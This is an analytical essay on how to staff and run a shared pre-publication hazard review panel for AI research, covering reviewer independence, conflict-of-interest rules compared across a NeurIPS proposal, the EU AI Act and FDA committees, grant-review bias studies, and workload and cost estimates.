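# Staffing, Conflicts of Interest and Leakage Risk in a Shared Review Panel for Hazardous AI Research

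## What a shared hazard review panel does and why it is hard to build

A shared hazard review panel reads AI research for several organizations before publication and rules on how much of it the authors should release. It is meant to catch the rare manuscript that would help someone do serious harm and to let the others through quickly. A rough model from biology is the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which was set up in the aftermath of the 2001 anthrax attacks and has advised on whether particular papers should be published. AI researchers have discussed a counterpart for years, but none appears to be running.

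Such a panel looks for information hazards, meaning true information whose spread could cause harm or help someone cause it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term along these lines in 2011, and *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) adopts his definition. That white paper comes from Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings AI companies together with academics and civil-society groups. Much of what scientific reviewers do is check that a result is correct, but this doesn't make the result any safer, because a recipe that works is more dangerous than one that fails.

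Much hazardous AI research is dual-use, meaning that the same findings serve legitimate and harmful ends. For example, if a language model can find exploitable flaws in software without human help, a company can use it to repair its own code, and an intruder can use it to break into someone else's systems. Defenders need the same training method and finished model that create the hazard.

A restriction is a ruling to redact part of a manuscript, delay it, share it only with approved people (controlled access) or withhold it. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, sort the choices by what is released, when, and to whom. For the flaw-finding model, a panel could have the authors publish their results without the training method, hold the paper for some months while software makers fix the flaws it has already found, or give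 the code only to vetted security teams. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, puts similar options on a four-step ladder, from full release through redaction and controlled access to delayed release. The ladder has no separate step for permanent withholding. Even at the last step, authors announce that a restriction exists and release the material once the risk has fallen.

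There is a case for restricting publication when in doubt, because a lab can release withheld work later but cannot recall a paper once it is online. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues (2023) stress this asymmetry in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, a study of how biology, cybersecurity and nuclear research handle dangerous information. But restriction also denies outside researchers the chance to find bugs and safety problems, and Whittlestone and Ovadya warn that it could give a few wealthy research groups and nations control over AI. A panel that restricted every doubtful case would do a good deal of harm, so it needs members who can judge which cases warrant restriction.

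### One manuscript's path through a panel

To submit the flaw-finding model, its developers would send the panel the paper, code, training data, prompts and model details, and their own account of how someone might misuse the work. The panel needs that account but cannot rely on it alone. As Partnership on AI points out, authors have a reason to leave out the worst risks if their own list decides the outcome. By the time a finished manuscript arrives, its authors have spent months on it, which is one reason Wasil and colleagues want researchers to consult reviewers while a project is still taking shape, particularly before a large training run.

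Screeners then read the abstract, skim the relevant parts and pass most papers without further review. Wasil and colleagues thought this would keep the workload light. OpenAI listed 18 publications for 2022, and they expected a single lab's board to send only three to ten decisions to full review. As an illustration, if that estimate is annual, a panel shared by five such labs would face 15 to 50 full reviews a year. The real number is probably higher now. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) describes new strains on peer review from machine-generated manuscripts that look publishable, and a panel's screeners would have to read those too.

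The flaw-finding paper can't be cleared from its abstract alone, so the panel has to assign it to a reviewer, and independent reviewers are scarce. The people best able to judge whether a new training method makes break-ins much cheaper are those who build similar systems, and most of them work for the authors' competitors. University researchers may not be independent either, since AI academics often hold company posts at the same time, as Partnership on AI notes. The panel may also want a security specialist from outside AI, whose employer has no reason to pay for the hours. Paying reviewers would help with part of this. MacKinlay and Riedel, the managing editors of a planned journal for AI alignment research, intend to do so because they regard reviewers' attention as the scarce resource (*An alignment journal coming soon*). But payment does not remove a conflict of interest that comes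 from a reviewer's employer.

Reviewers can gain a competitive advantage from the submissions they read. The forum post *Private alignment research sharing and coordination* describes a hypothetical independent researcher who stumbles on a trick that makes models learn and generalize unusually fast. Such a trick is both valuable and hazardous because it works and others can copy it. A reviewer from a rival lab has to learn the method to assess its danger, and cannot forget it afterwards. Even if he copies nothing from the file, knowing that the approach succeeded helps his own team decide where to spend its computing budget.

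During review, a host institution stores the file and controls who may read it. A thief would find more in this file than in the eventual paper, because it contains the unredacted code, perhaps the model, and the analysis of how to misuse both. Partnership on AI worried that a published discussion of misuse could give malicious readers a roadmap, and a review file also contains the tools to follow it. Because a shared panel collects these files from several companies, one break-in could expose the most dangerous work of all of them.

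The panel might advise researchers to publish their results, leave out the training method and give software makers some months with the code, but the researchers don't have to follow this advice. A firm that dislikes it can still publish through a journal, preprint server, company blog or code repository. Even full compliance has a limited effect, because a competitor may be close to the same result. *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* (Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, 2019) reports on an exercise in which AI researchers played a review panel, and notes that a decision not to publish may only delay similar work by a few months or years. The benefit depends on what defenders can do in that time. They could do a great deal about software flaws, but perhaps very little about a general improvement in training, which no one can patch.

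Weak authority also discourages firms from joining. Navaie argues that a lab that adopts stricter research norms alone takes on documentation, outside checks and hazard reviews while its competitors continue at full speed. He calls this a coordination failure. The description fits a voluntary panel well, because each company might want all of them to submit their dangerous work but still prefer not to go first.

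These difficulties are harder to manage because the remedy for one can worsen another. Barring company employees from the panel protects authors from their rivals but shrinks an already small pool of reviewers. Adding reviewers spreads the work, but the risk of a leak grows as more people see each submission. Strict secrecy protects the contents but makes it harder for outsiders to tell a careful restriction from one that happens to suit a member company. A panel without legal power also gets only the manuscripts that firms choose to send, and their willingness to send them depends on how well it has handled these other problems.

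### Internal boards, peer review and model audits

Wasil and colleagues describe how a company's own staff could do this job instead, through a Catastrophic Risk Review Board inside each lab. The board would have at least one member from each of the technical safety, governance and security teams. In their example, five volunteers decide from the abstract and a quick skim whether a paper needs review. If it does, they read it in full, consider the short- and long-term effects of release, and write to the lab's leaders recommending publication, no publication, or publication with changes such as removing training details. They would work to a deadline, perhaps two weeks. A questionnaire would prompt them to consider, among other things, whether the work speeds up competition between labs and whether a narrower release would bring most of the benefit. Each lab would decide whether the board's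 recommendations were binding.

Companies had already taken steps toward this kind of review. Wasil and colleagues cite a DeepMind committee that met every two weeks to discuss projects, papers and collaborations, and the AI startup Conjecture had an *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022).

An internal board avoids most of the trouble described above. No competitor reads the manuscript, no outside host stores it, and the leaders who receive the advice have the power to enforce it. But the board lacks independence. Wasil and colleagues concede that a member who knows the leaders are excited about a paper may expect retaliation for opposing it. A firm that wants to keep a profitable method to itself can just as easily call the method hazardous. Whittlestone and Ovadya argue that established processes and institutions for publication decisions would stop labs from using misuse as an excuse for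 secrecy. Outsiders are better placed to notice when a hazardous paper is approved or a safe one is withheld, and that is the strongest reason to accept the extra exposure of a shared panel.

Ordinary peer review also brings in outsiders, but they judge whether a paper is sound, new and significant. A paper on breaking into hospitals' computers could meet all three criteria. Partnership on AI concluded that judging consequences takes different expertise and recommended a separate process, staffed from several disciplines. Some editors want a narrower review. MacKinlay and Riedel plan an ethics review for demonstrable, immediate harms and doubt that a journal can assess a paper's long-term effect on the world with much certainty. That doubt is fair, and it also applies to a hazard panel, whose members would have to make such forecasts as part of their job.

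A model audit examines a system instead of a text. A third-party evaluator (an organization outside the AI companies that tests models or examines safety claims) tests what a particular model can do and whether its safeguards work. The flaw-finding model might pass such an audit because it refuses requests from strangers. Its developers could then publish the training method, and a reader could use it to build a copy without those refusals.

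### From a dinner exercise to the 2026 proposals

The argument over restricting AI research grew heated in February 2019, when OpenAI published a paper on its language model GPT-2 but withheld the full trained model, citing fears of malicious use. Some researchers supported the decision. Whittlestone and Ovadya recount that others thought it futile or suspected that OpenAI wanted publicity. In early March, Partnership on AI and OpenAI invited members of the field to a dinner where they acted as the review panel of an imaginary technology company. They considered fictional breakthroughs in video synthesis, conversational and reading models, and automatic detection of software vulnerabilities.

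Leibowicz and colleagues surveyed 20 AI researchers afterwards. Some favored openness in almost all cases, some favored review before publication, and others favored sharing within trusted groups. The respondents agreed that if the field was going to restrict research at all, everyone should follow the same rules instead of each organization setting its own. The hosts called the sample unscientific, and it is too small to show what AI researchers in general believed, but it is early evidence that people who disagreed about restriction could still want common rules for it.

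In a 2021 white paper, Partnership on AI made six recommendations to three groups. It asked individual researchers to report more about their work, including its likely consequences and the computing power it used, and to make discussion of consequences normal. It asked research leaders to review consequences earlier and commend staff who spotted risks. It asked conferences and journals to have peer reviewers assess how seriously authors had engaged with consequences, and to have a separate group judge the risks. None of the six would create a body shared between organizations, but as further work, Partnership on AI encouraged the field to explore an equivalent of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), preferably before a disaster prompted it. It was unsure how much such a body could achieve, since the NSABB had once recommended redactions and then reversed itself after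 the authors revised their manuscript.

Two years later, Wasil and colleagues proposed that reviews take place inside each lab "for now". They wrote that an outside organization could manage the board in future, and they left the idea of a board shared between labs to later work.

Two proposals from 2026 come closer to a shared panel. Under Navaie's, a committee with at least one reviewer unaffiliated with the study would decide each case in which safety researchers want to withhold material. For most research, a new committee would form for each restriction and include the study's own principal investigator, so it would not be a standing panel that several organizations share.

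*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, set up a confidential panel to review papers that claim a powerful model is safe but rely on evidence withheld as too sensitive to publish. The panel's members, mostly from universities and government AI safety institutes, would judge whether the evidence supports the claim and whether it needs to be withheld.

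That is a standing panel with access to dangerous files, but its main job is to check whether a paper's claims hold. In the proposal's invented example, researchers report that their model stays below a danger threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, based on 2,400 test prompts that they cannot release. The panel studies the prompts and the scoring, and readers get a short public statement that the claim holds within its stated scope, with three caveats. A hazard review panel would instead check whether anything in the public version of the paper could help someone make a weapon.

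No known public record shows a shared panel reviewing AI manuscripts as of December 2026, though companies could have a private arrangement. The closest plan is a safety standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, citing CNN, traces the talks to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He proposed a US-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerages police themselves. The planned body would test advanced models before deployment, but a paper explaining how to build a dangerous model could still be published without the body reviewing it.

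## Recruiting reviewers who are both qualified and independent

To rule on the flaw-finding manuscript, a reviewer has to judge how much it would add to what an attacker can already do. The reviewer therefore needs to know how well existing systems, including unpublished ones, find flaws, and which steps in the new training method would be too difficult for a competent outsider.

A panel's founders can recruit from five main pools. The table describes typical members of each, and individuals will often differ.

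| Pool | What they know | Who pays them | What they may want next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current lab staff | Current methods, including unpublished ones, and what they cost to run | A company that submits manuscripts or competes with one that does | Promotion, or a higher price for their shares |
| Former lab staff | The same, up to the day they left | A new employer, though they may still own shares in the old one | A way back into a lab, or proof that they were right to leave |
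| Academics | Theory, measurement and published methods, but often less about the largest systems | Universities and grant funders, sometimes with company money | Grants, computing power, access to company models or an industry job |
| Government institute staff | How new models perform in tests, and in some cases what security agencies know about attackers | The state | Promotion under the current political leadership, or a better-paid job at a lab |
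| Third-party evaluators | How to draw dangerous abilities out of a finished model | Donors, governments or the companies they test | The next contract, and access to the next model |

Former lab staff seem a natural compromise because they know how the work is done and no longer answer to the company, but their knowledge goes out of date. Someone who leaves a lab at the start of a three-year term will end it judging new methods by what was normal three years earlier. A researcher who resigned over safety may also lean towards restriction, and one who hopes to return may not want to annoy the lab.

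Third-party evaluators have experience handling dangerous material and disagreeing with companies, but they can test a closed model only if its developer gives them access. An evaluator whose staff voted to withhold a company's paper might have more trouble getting access to that company's next model.

Vishwarupe and colleagues, whose NeurIPS proposal is the most detailed staffing plan for a comparable panel, say that the pool of qualified reviewers is small and partly overlaps with the labs, but they don't estimate its size. Overall figures for AI employment would not provide an estimate, because few AI researchers can judge whether a paper helps someone make a pathogen. The panel's founders would have to count the qualified people themselves, separately for each kind of hazard.

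Suppose, hypothetically, that 300 people worldwide could judge the flaw-finding manuscript and 200 of them work for AI developers. If half of the other 100 have recently taken a developer's money, 50 remain eligible. If one in five of those agrees to serve, the panel has 10 candidates, barely enough to fill seven seats before any recusals. In this example, doubling the share who agree to serve would add as many people as dropping the funding rule. Founders who are short of reviewers should therefore try better pay and lighter duties before they relax their standards of independence.

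### What grant reviewers know about their own field, and how they favor it

Medical research provides evidence on what a panel loses by turning away people close to the work. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, the economist Danielle Li (2017) studied grant review at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where committees of working scientists score applications from their peers. Li found that evaluators were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area.

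The design and most of the figures below come from Li's 2013 draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, and the published figures may differ. Li linked almost 100,000 applications to the committees that judged them. She counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Comparing related and unrelated applicants directly would be misleading, because better scientists attract more citations and probably also write better applications.

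Li got around this by using the difference between permanent and temporary committee members. Permanent members serve four-year terms and typically take eight to ten applications each per meeting. Temporary members come in as needed and take one or two, so they have less influence, but their scientific records are similar. Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same total number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members. Any difference in their success should then come from having a more influential reviewer in their own field.

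Li also needed to know how good the rejected applications were. Applicants for these large grants often have the research nearly finished and publish it even if they get no money. So she matched application titles to papers the same scientists published soon after the review, too early for the grant to have paid for them, and counted the papers' later citations.

Each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1 percent, about as much as an increase of a quarter of a standard deviation in quality. Since roughly 21 percent of applications won funding, this is a gain of less than one percentage point. Committees were also better at identifying strong applications when at least one permanent member worked in the applicant's area. The correlation Li used to measure this was over 50 percent higher for those applicants.

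She then estimated that if committees treated related applicants as if they were unrelated, removing both the favoritism and the extra knowledge, the quality of the funded research would fall by two to three percent, measured by citations and publications. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) gives about 3 percent for the published version. According to the published abstract, the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias, so the advantage is modest.

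Specialists see differences in quality that other capable scientists miss, so a hazard panel would lose that insight by excluding them. But specialists also favor work like their own even when no employer stands to gain, so a panel made up entirely of academics would have biases too.

The study can't show whether a panel should admit employees of the authors' competitors. NIH rules barred applicants' co-authors, advisers and colleagues, so Li measured only the bias of reviewers who shared a research interest with applicants. A lab employee has a salary and perhaps shares at stake, which could produce a much larger bias than a liking for one's own subfield.

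Reviewers might also be biased against work close to their own. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* (2016) cites an experiment with blinded review in which reviewers whose work was closer to the applicant's gave harsher evaluations. In hazard review, an employee of a rival lab could exaggerate a paper's danger to delay it, or play the danger down because his own lab plans to publish something similar. A panel that doesn't know the direction of a bias can't correct for it with a simple adjustment.

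Hazard rulings also lack a measure like citations. A withheld paper leaves no record of the harm it would have done, and investigators may never trace an attack back to a published one. Even with such a record, an average would be a poor measure of the panel's rulings, because the harm from one hazardous paper could outweigh years of good rulings, whereas a funding committee can tolerate many slightly poor choices.

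The expectation of bias also does harm. In *When the Experts Are Biased*, Love reports Li's concern that researchers who expect bias against their field or institution will put less effort into their research and applications. Companies that expect unfair treatment from rivals on a voluntary panel can simply send it fewer manuscripts.

### Testing the NeurIPS membership rules

Vishwarupe and colleagues lean towards independence. Their panel would have five to seven members serving fixed three-year terms. Three groups could vote:

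- Tenured or tenure-track academics in machine learning, AI safety or measurement theory who have had no funding from a leading AI lab in the past 24 months.
- Staff of national AI safety institutes.
- Researchers from established third-party evaluators, provided that no single leading developer supplies most of the evaluator's funding.

The proposal includes the evaluators only in its appendix on governance. Industry researchers could serve as non-voting consultants on particular submissions when the voting members lack the necessary expertise, and the panel's public statement would record their contributions.

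These rules suit a panel that checks whether evidence supports a safety claim, as its designers intended. They work less well for manuscripts that report flaws. A professor of computer security or a virologist would not qualify under the academic heading unless she also worked in one of the three listed fields. Independent researchers and postdocs also do not qualify. Widening the list of disciplines would be the easiest fix, because it would add knowledge of how attackers work without admitting anyone from a lab. The proposal partly compensates by sending each submission to an institution with the right specialty, such as an evaluator experienced in cyberattacks.

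The funding rule for evaluators would allow an organization to get 40 percent of its income from each of two developers, and so 80 percent from the industry. A hazard panel would do better to cap the total share from all the companies that submit manuscripts.

The rules don't mention former lab staff, and the 24-month condition applies only to academics. A researcher could therefore leave a lab, join a government institute and vote almost immediately on papers from the former employer's competitors. Some would call this a loophole, but it is also the quickest way to bring in voting reviewers with recent knowledge of lab methods. Founders might reasonably keep it for cases that don't involve the former employer or its close rivals.

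Otherwise that knowledge has to come from consultants. Denying them a vote limits their influence less than one might expect, because members consult them on the points that members can't check. In Li's model of this situation, a reviewer advises a committee that decides whether to fund a grant. If the grant is related to his own work, he can judge its quality more precisely, but he also gets a private benefit, B, when the committee funds it. Let U be the value of what the committee could do with the money instead. An unbiased reviewer recommends funding when he expects quality to exceed U, while a biased one recommends it when he expects quality to exceed U − B.

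As long as the consultant's bias, B, is small, the committee does best to follow his advice, even though it knows he is slightly too generous. Above a certain level of bias, his advice carries no information, and the committee rejects every related application. An NIH committee can accept this because it turns down most applicants anyway. A hazard panel that ignores its consultant has no such safe default, because publishing may release a dangerous method and restricting penalizes the authors for someone else's conflict of interest.

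Once the list of disciplines is wider, the rules probably leave enough expertise to review manuscripts that apply published methods to a dangerous task. They leave too little to review new training methods whose importance depends on what labs already do in private. For manuscripts on such methods, the panel could ask two consultants from different companies narrow factual questions, such as how long a skilled team would need to rebuild the system from the public version of the paper. If the consultants answered separately and in writing, the voting members could at least compare their answers, though using a second consultant would mean that one more person had seen the file.

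### Government reviewers and their superiors

The plan relies heavily on national institutes, which would supply both voting members and secure systems. Although their staff don't work for the authors' competitors, they do work for politicians. The US institute, the Commerce Department unit that tests advanced AI models, had a turbulent 2026 and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

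In April its new director, Collin Burns, lost the job within days. *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article relaying reporting by The Washington Post, cites sources who said officials pushed him out because he had worked at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in July that his successor, Chris Fall, had resigned after three months. If the sources' account of Burns's departure is right, the lab experience that would make someone a good hazard reviewer can also lead to that person's removal from a government post.

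In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

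ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, cites two unnamed former officials who said CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and Congress had been asking why since August. Critics feared officials might alter or mute its findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

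Much of this rests on anonymous sources, and none of these accounts describes officials changing a finding. Still, outsiders can't check the center's unpublished reports for changes. The pressure could also push a reviewer either way. An administration that wants to help the industry might prefer leniency, while one in a dispute with a company might welcome a ruling against it.

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose spreading the work across institutes in several countries because a change of administration could disable a host. This keeps the panel from losing everything at once, but it doesn't protect a reviewer whose superior applies pressure over a case. A panel could limit each government to one vote and have each reviewer's agency promise in writing not to instruct the reviewer or require advance approval of rulings. It should also appoint a named person rather than give the seat to the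 agency, because a seat tied to the CAISSI director's job would have changed hands several times in 2026.

### How many reviewers the panel would need

Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that each submission would take 40 to 60 panel-hours, shared among the five to seven members. That is eight or nine hours per person. If a hazard panel received 500 manuscripts a year and the whole panel read everything, it would need 20,000 to 30,000 hours, or 11 to 17 full-time people working 1,800 hours a year. The figure of 500 is illustrative and far above the 15 to 50 full reviews suggested earlier for five labs.

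The estimate is a projection for a pilot that no one has run, and it covers checking safety claims rather than reviewing hazards. Checking a safety claim means studying evidence the authors have already assembled, but a hazard reviewer may have to work out what an attacker could do with the manuscript, perhaps by trying it, which could take much longer. The estimate also leaves out the cost of secure systems, which the host would pay.

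Part-time members could not easily handle this load. The NeurIPS pilot would take at most five papers per conference cycle, so each member would work for about a week. At that pace, 500 manuscripts would need 100 panels, or 500 to 700 people, all of whom would see dangerous work. The hypothetical pool above had only 10 candidates. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) warns that a part-time board may lack the time to review a company's risk management properly, and that most members may lack the expertise to do so. Both warnings apply at least as strongly to hazard review.

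Screening would reduce the workload more than any other change. The table compares four arrangements for 500 manuscripts, assuming that one screener spends an hour on each. In the second row, three members each spend eight hours per manuscript reading it in full, and the others spend an hour on their summary.

| Arrangement | Hours a year | Full-time people |
|---|---|---|
| Whole panel reads every manuscript | 20,000–30,000 | 11.1–16.7 |
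| Three members read each manuscript, the rest read a summary | 13,000–14,000 | 7.2–7.8 |
| Screeners send 30 percent to the whole panel | 6,500–9,500 | 3.6–5.3 |
| Screeners send 10 percent to the whole panel | 2,500–3,500 | 1.4–1.9 |

The second arrangement resembles NIH practice, in which up to three reviewers assess an application before the committee discusses it. The arrangement saves less time than screening, but it keeps the full file away from the other members. A panel could use both.

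NIH committees also screen, and Li reports that they reject the weakest third to half of applications without discussion, based on the first reviewers' scores. A wrongly rejected applicant could resubmit up to two more times in the period she studied. A hazard panel's screeners instead set aside the manuscripts that look safe, and if they are wrong, a dangerous paper goes online permanently. Leaving screening to the most junior staff would therefore be a mistake.

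The panel could check its screeners by sending a random 5 percent of the cleared manuscripts to full review. With 450 cleared, that is about 23 manuscripts and roughly 900 to 1,400 hours, or half to three-quarters of a full-time position. That seems a reasonable amount of work to find out whether the arrangement in the table that needs the least staff time is missing hazards.

Vishwarupe and colleagues also propose letting a single specialist sign off on material unrelated to weapons, cyberattacks, deception or large-scale risk. This would help a hazard panel very little, because manuscripts on those subjects are the main reason to have one.

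Submissions also surge before conference deadlines, which annual averages don't show. A panel with just enough staff for 500 evenly spaced manuscripts would fall behind when authors are least willing to wait. It needs either spare capacity or specialists on call.

### Pay, secondment and turnover

A full-time staff of 11 to 17 reviewers would cost $5.5 million to $8.5 million a year, assuming each costs $500,000 with overheads. ABC News puts CAISSI's entire allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. If screeners forwarded only 10 percent of manuscripts to the reviewers, the cost would be less than $1 million a year under the same assumption.

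The source of reviewers' pay affects their independence as much as the amount does. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that host institutions pay members an honorarium, with the foundation behind NeurIPS as a fallback. A hazard panel that reviews manuscripts for companies could charge them per manuscript, but it would then depend on its heaviest users, and every company would have a reason to submit less. A fixed annual contribution from each company, committed for several years, avoids both problems. The panel should pay reviewers itself, at a rate that doesn't vary with their rulings.

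Secondment, in which an employer lends someone to the panel for a fixed period, would give the panel full-time reviewers with current knowledge of lab work. There is a precedent in the nuclear industry, where operators use each other's staff as inspectors. But a secondee expects to return to their employer, which could bias their judgment in cases involving that employer or its main rival. If the lab also keeps paying the salary, the secondee is hardly more independent than its other employees. Under the NeurIPS rules, someone seconded from a lab could not vote anyway, so labs could lend consultants and universities could lend voting members. A university would need money to cover the person's teaching.

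Fixed terms bring in people with newer knowledge, but the panel has to train them. With three-year terms, a staff of 17 would lose about six people a year. If each newcomer needed two months (300 hours) to learn the job, training would take 1,800 hours a year, the equivalent of one full-time reviewer. The panel should stagger the terms so that experienced members remain each year.

A hazard panel could replace members more easily if, like NIH committees, it moved reviewers between temporary and permanent roles. Li found that 40 percent of the temporary reviewers at a given NIH meeting would later serve as permanent members, and that 35 percent of permanent members would later return as temporary ones. The panel could try out specialists on single cases before offering them a term, and call former members back when a deadline brings too many manuscripts. Reviewers who return to research between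 cases would also keep their knowledge more current than full-time staff can.

Members may also leave all at once. Schuett and colleagues describe how Google closed an external AI council a week after announcing it, amid opposition to some of its members. The ethics board at Axon, which makes tasers, lasted three years before nine of its eleven members resigned because the company had announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. Hazard reviewers might do the same if companies published against their advice, and the panel would have to replace them from an already small pool.

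## Deciding when a reviewer must step aside

A reviewer who meets the panel's membership rules may still have to step aside from a particular case under its recusal rules. A computer security professor with no industry funding might judge most manuscripts fairly, but she should not review the flaw-finding paper if she supervised its lead author's doctorate.

A reviewer's tie may not change her ruling. The Association for Information Systems (AIS 2026) distinguishes actual from perceived conflicts of interest and notes that either can exist without the other. A voluntary panel has to worry about both, because companies that distrust it can stop submitting. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* warns science academies that allegations of conflict or bias can undermine a report, however competent its authors are.

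### The ties that matter in AI

Salary is the most obvious financial tie to a lab, but a reviewer who left two years ago may still hold stock worth more than several years of her current pay. If the company is private, she may be unable to sell quickly, so the panel can't always remove the conflict by asking her to sell.

An academic whose experiments run on a company's donated cloud credits may depend on them as much as on cash, and early access to an unreleased model can be just as valuable. If the panel's rule mentions only "funding", reviewers won't know whether to declare these. The rule should list both and count credits at the price an ordinary customer would pay.

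Co-authorship is a poor sign of friendship or shared credit in AI, though it is commonly used as one. Technical reports on large models can list hundreds of authors, many of whom have never met, so a reviewer who contributed one test could be counted as connected to most of a lab. The panel could ignore papers with more than, say, 30 authors unless the reviewer and the co-author worked on the same part.

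Family ties are an obvious reason to step aside. Pending job offers deserve more attention than they usually get, because labs recruit from the same universities, institutes and evaluators that would supply the panel. A reviewer negotiating a salary with the lab whose paper is under review has more to gain from pleasing it than one who left it last year, but a rule that covers only past ties would not apply to him.

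Conflicts involving shared donors or ideology are the hardest to write rules for. One foundation might support both a reviewer's institute and the group that wrote the manuscript, or hold a stake in the company that did. A reviewer might also have argued for years that labs publish too much. AIS counts this kind of investment in an outcome as an indicator of conflict, for instance when a paper would confirm or refute the evaluator's own work. But nearly everyone qualified to judge hazardous research has an opinion about publishing it, so recusing people for their opinions would leave the panel with few qualified members. The panel would do better to appoint members who disagree with each other, and to recuse people for their views only if they have publicly prejudged the manuscript itself.

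Rules against favoritism also miss reviewers who would gain from delaying a rival's paper, including a competing lab's staff and any professor whose main grant comes from that lab.

Rivals can also be too lenient. AIS describes "reciprocal handling", in which an editor oversees a paper by someone who is overseeing the editor's own paper at the same journal. On a panel shared by five labs, this could happen all the time. A reviewer with ties to one lab might rule on a second lab's manuscript in March, knowing that a reviewer with ties to the second lab will rule on his colleagues' work in April. The two could go easy on each other without discussing it, or answer one harsh ruling with another. AIS found that a widely used journal submission system has no automatic check for reciprocal handling, so the panel would have to build its own.

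### Three sets of rules, clause by clause

The NeurIPS proposal from Vishwarupe and colleagues has the most specific rules written for AI reviewers. Article 68 of the European Union's AI Act sets up a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has outside experts vote on questions about new drugs. They count as temporary government employees, so a federal criminal statute on conflicts of interest applies to them, along with softer rules on the appearance of bias.

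| Tie or procedure | NeurIPS proposal | EU AI Act | FDA committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Lab employees cannot vote | Experts must be independent of every AI provider | Recusal if the matter affects the employer's finances |
| Research funding | Recusal if the authors' organization provided any in the past 24 months | No separate clause | Current financial interests count; officials can also weigh work that ended in the past year |
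| Shares | Recusal above ordinary index-fund exposure | No separate clause | Recusal above small exempt amounts; diversified funds are exempt |
| Co-authorship | Recusal for five years | No separate clause | No fixed period |
| Family | Recusal if immediate family work for the authors' organization | No separate clause | A spouse's or minor child's finances count as the member's own |
| Job offer | No clause | No separate clause | Negotiations over future employment count |
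| Tie to the authors' competitor | Covered mainly by the membership rules | Covered by independence from every provider | Counts if the matter affects the competitor's finances |
| Waiver | None | None in the Act | Possible if the need for the member outweighs the conflict |
| What the public sees | Names of recused members | Each expert's declaration of interests | Waivers, normally before the meeting |

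The NeurIPS clauses are easy to apply, but most cover only ties to the organization that submitted the paper. A government scientist whose husband works for that organization's main competitor could still vote on the paper. A hazard panel should extend the family clause to competitors and add a clause on job negotiations, which it could copy almost directly from the US statute.

The look-back periods are also uneven. A single joint paper from four years ago disqualifies a reviewer, while a large grant that ended 25 months ago does not. Five years is a long look-back period for co-authorship in a field this young, even if friendships last longer than financial dependence. In a small specialty, it could remove most of the people who understand the work. Two years for ordinary co-authorship, with a longer period for doctoral supervisors and their students, seems a better balance.

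Vishwarupe and colleagues also want to hide the authors' names from the panel, which makes favoritism harder. But members have to reaffirm their declarations when they receive a submission, and they can't declare a tie to someone whose name they don't know. The host knows the names, so it would have to compare them with the members' declarations before sending anything. A hazard panel should check for conflicts first even if the names weren't hidden, because a reviewer who discovers a conflict halfway through the file has already learned the method and might misuse it, however he votes.

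Authors could petition within seven days to move their submission to another host because of a conflict of interest or past hostility. A hazard panel should also let them object to individual reviewers if they give reasons, but it shouldn't give them a veto, because a company could use one to remove the strictest reviewer from every case.

The EU rule is the strictest on employment and the least specific about everything else. Read literally, its requirement that experts be independent of any provider of AI systems could exclude staff of a hospital that built its own diagnostic software. The Act sets no look-back period in years and leaves the AI Office to devise procedures for managing conflicts. It does require every expert's declaration to be public, so outsiders could notice a tie the office missed.

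Of the three sets of rules, only the FDA's have a formal way to keep a conflicted expert, known as a waiver. Congress required the FDA to reduce its rate of waivers in 2007, then dropped that requirement in 2012 amid complaints that committees had trouble filling seats.

Whatever conflict rules a hazard panel adopts should cover its staff. The IPCC (2024), the UN's climate science panel, applies its conflict policy to the professional staff of its technical support units as well as to its authors and review editors. A hazard panel's screeners would clear most manuscripts without anyone else reading them, so a screener with a conflict of interest could do more damage than a member with one.

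### How FDA committee members with industry ties voted

Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, tested whether committee members with financial ties vote differently. She collected 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 drug committee meetings between 1997 and 2011, and the members' reported financial interests. She compared the votes of members with no ties, members tied only to the company seeking approval (the sponsor), and members tied to both the sponsor and its competitors.

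Compared with members who had no ties, members tied only to the sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favor, which would raise an even chance of a yes vote to about 60 percent. Members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone had almost five times the odds, which would raise an even chance to about 83 percent. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors were no more likely to favor the sponsor than members with no ties.

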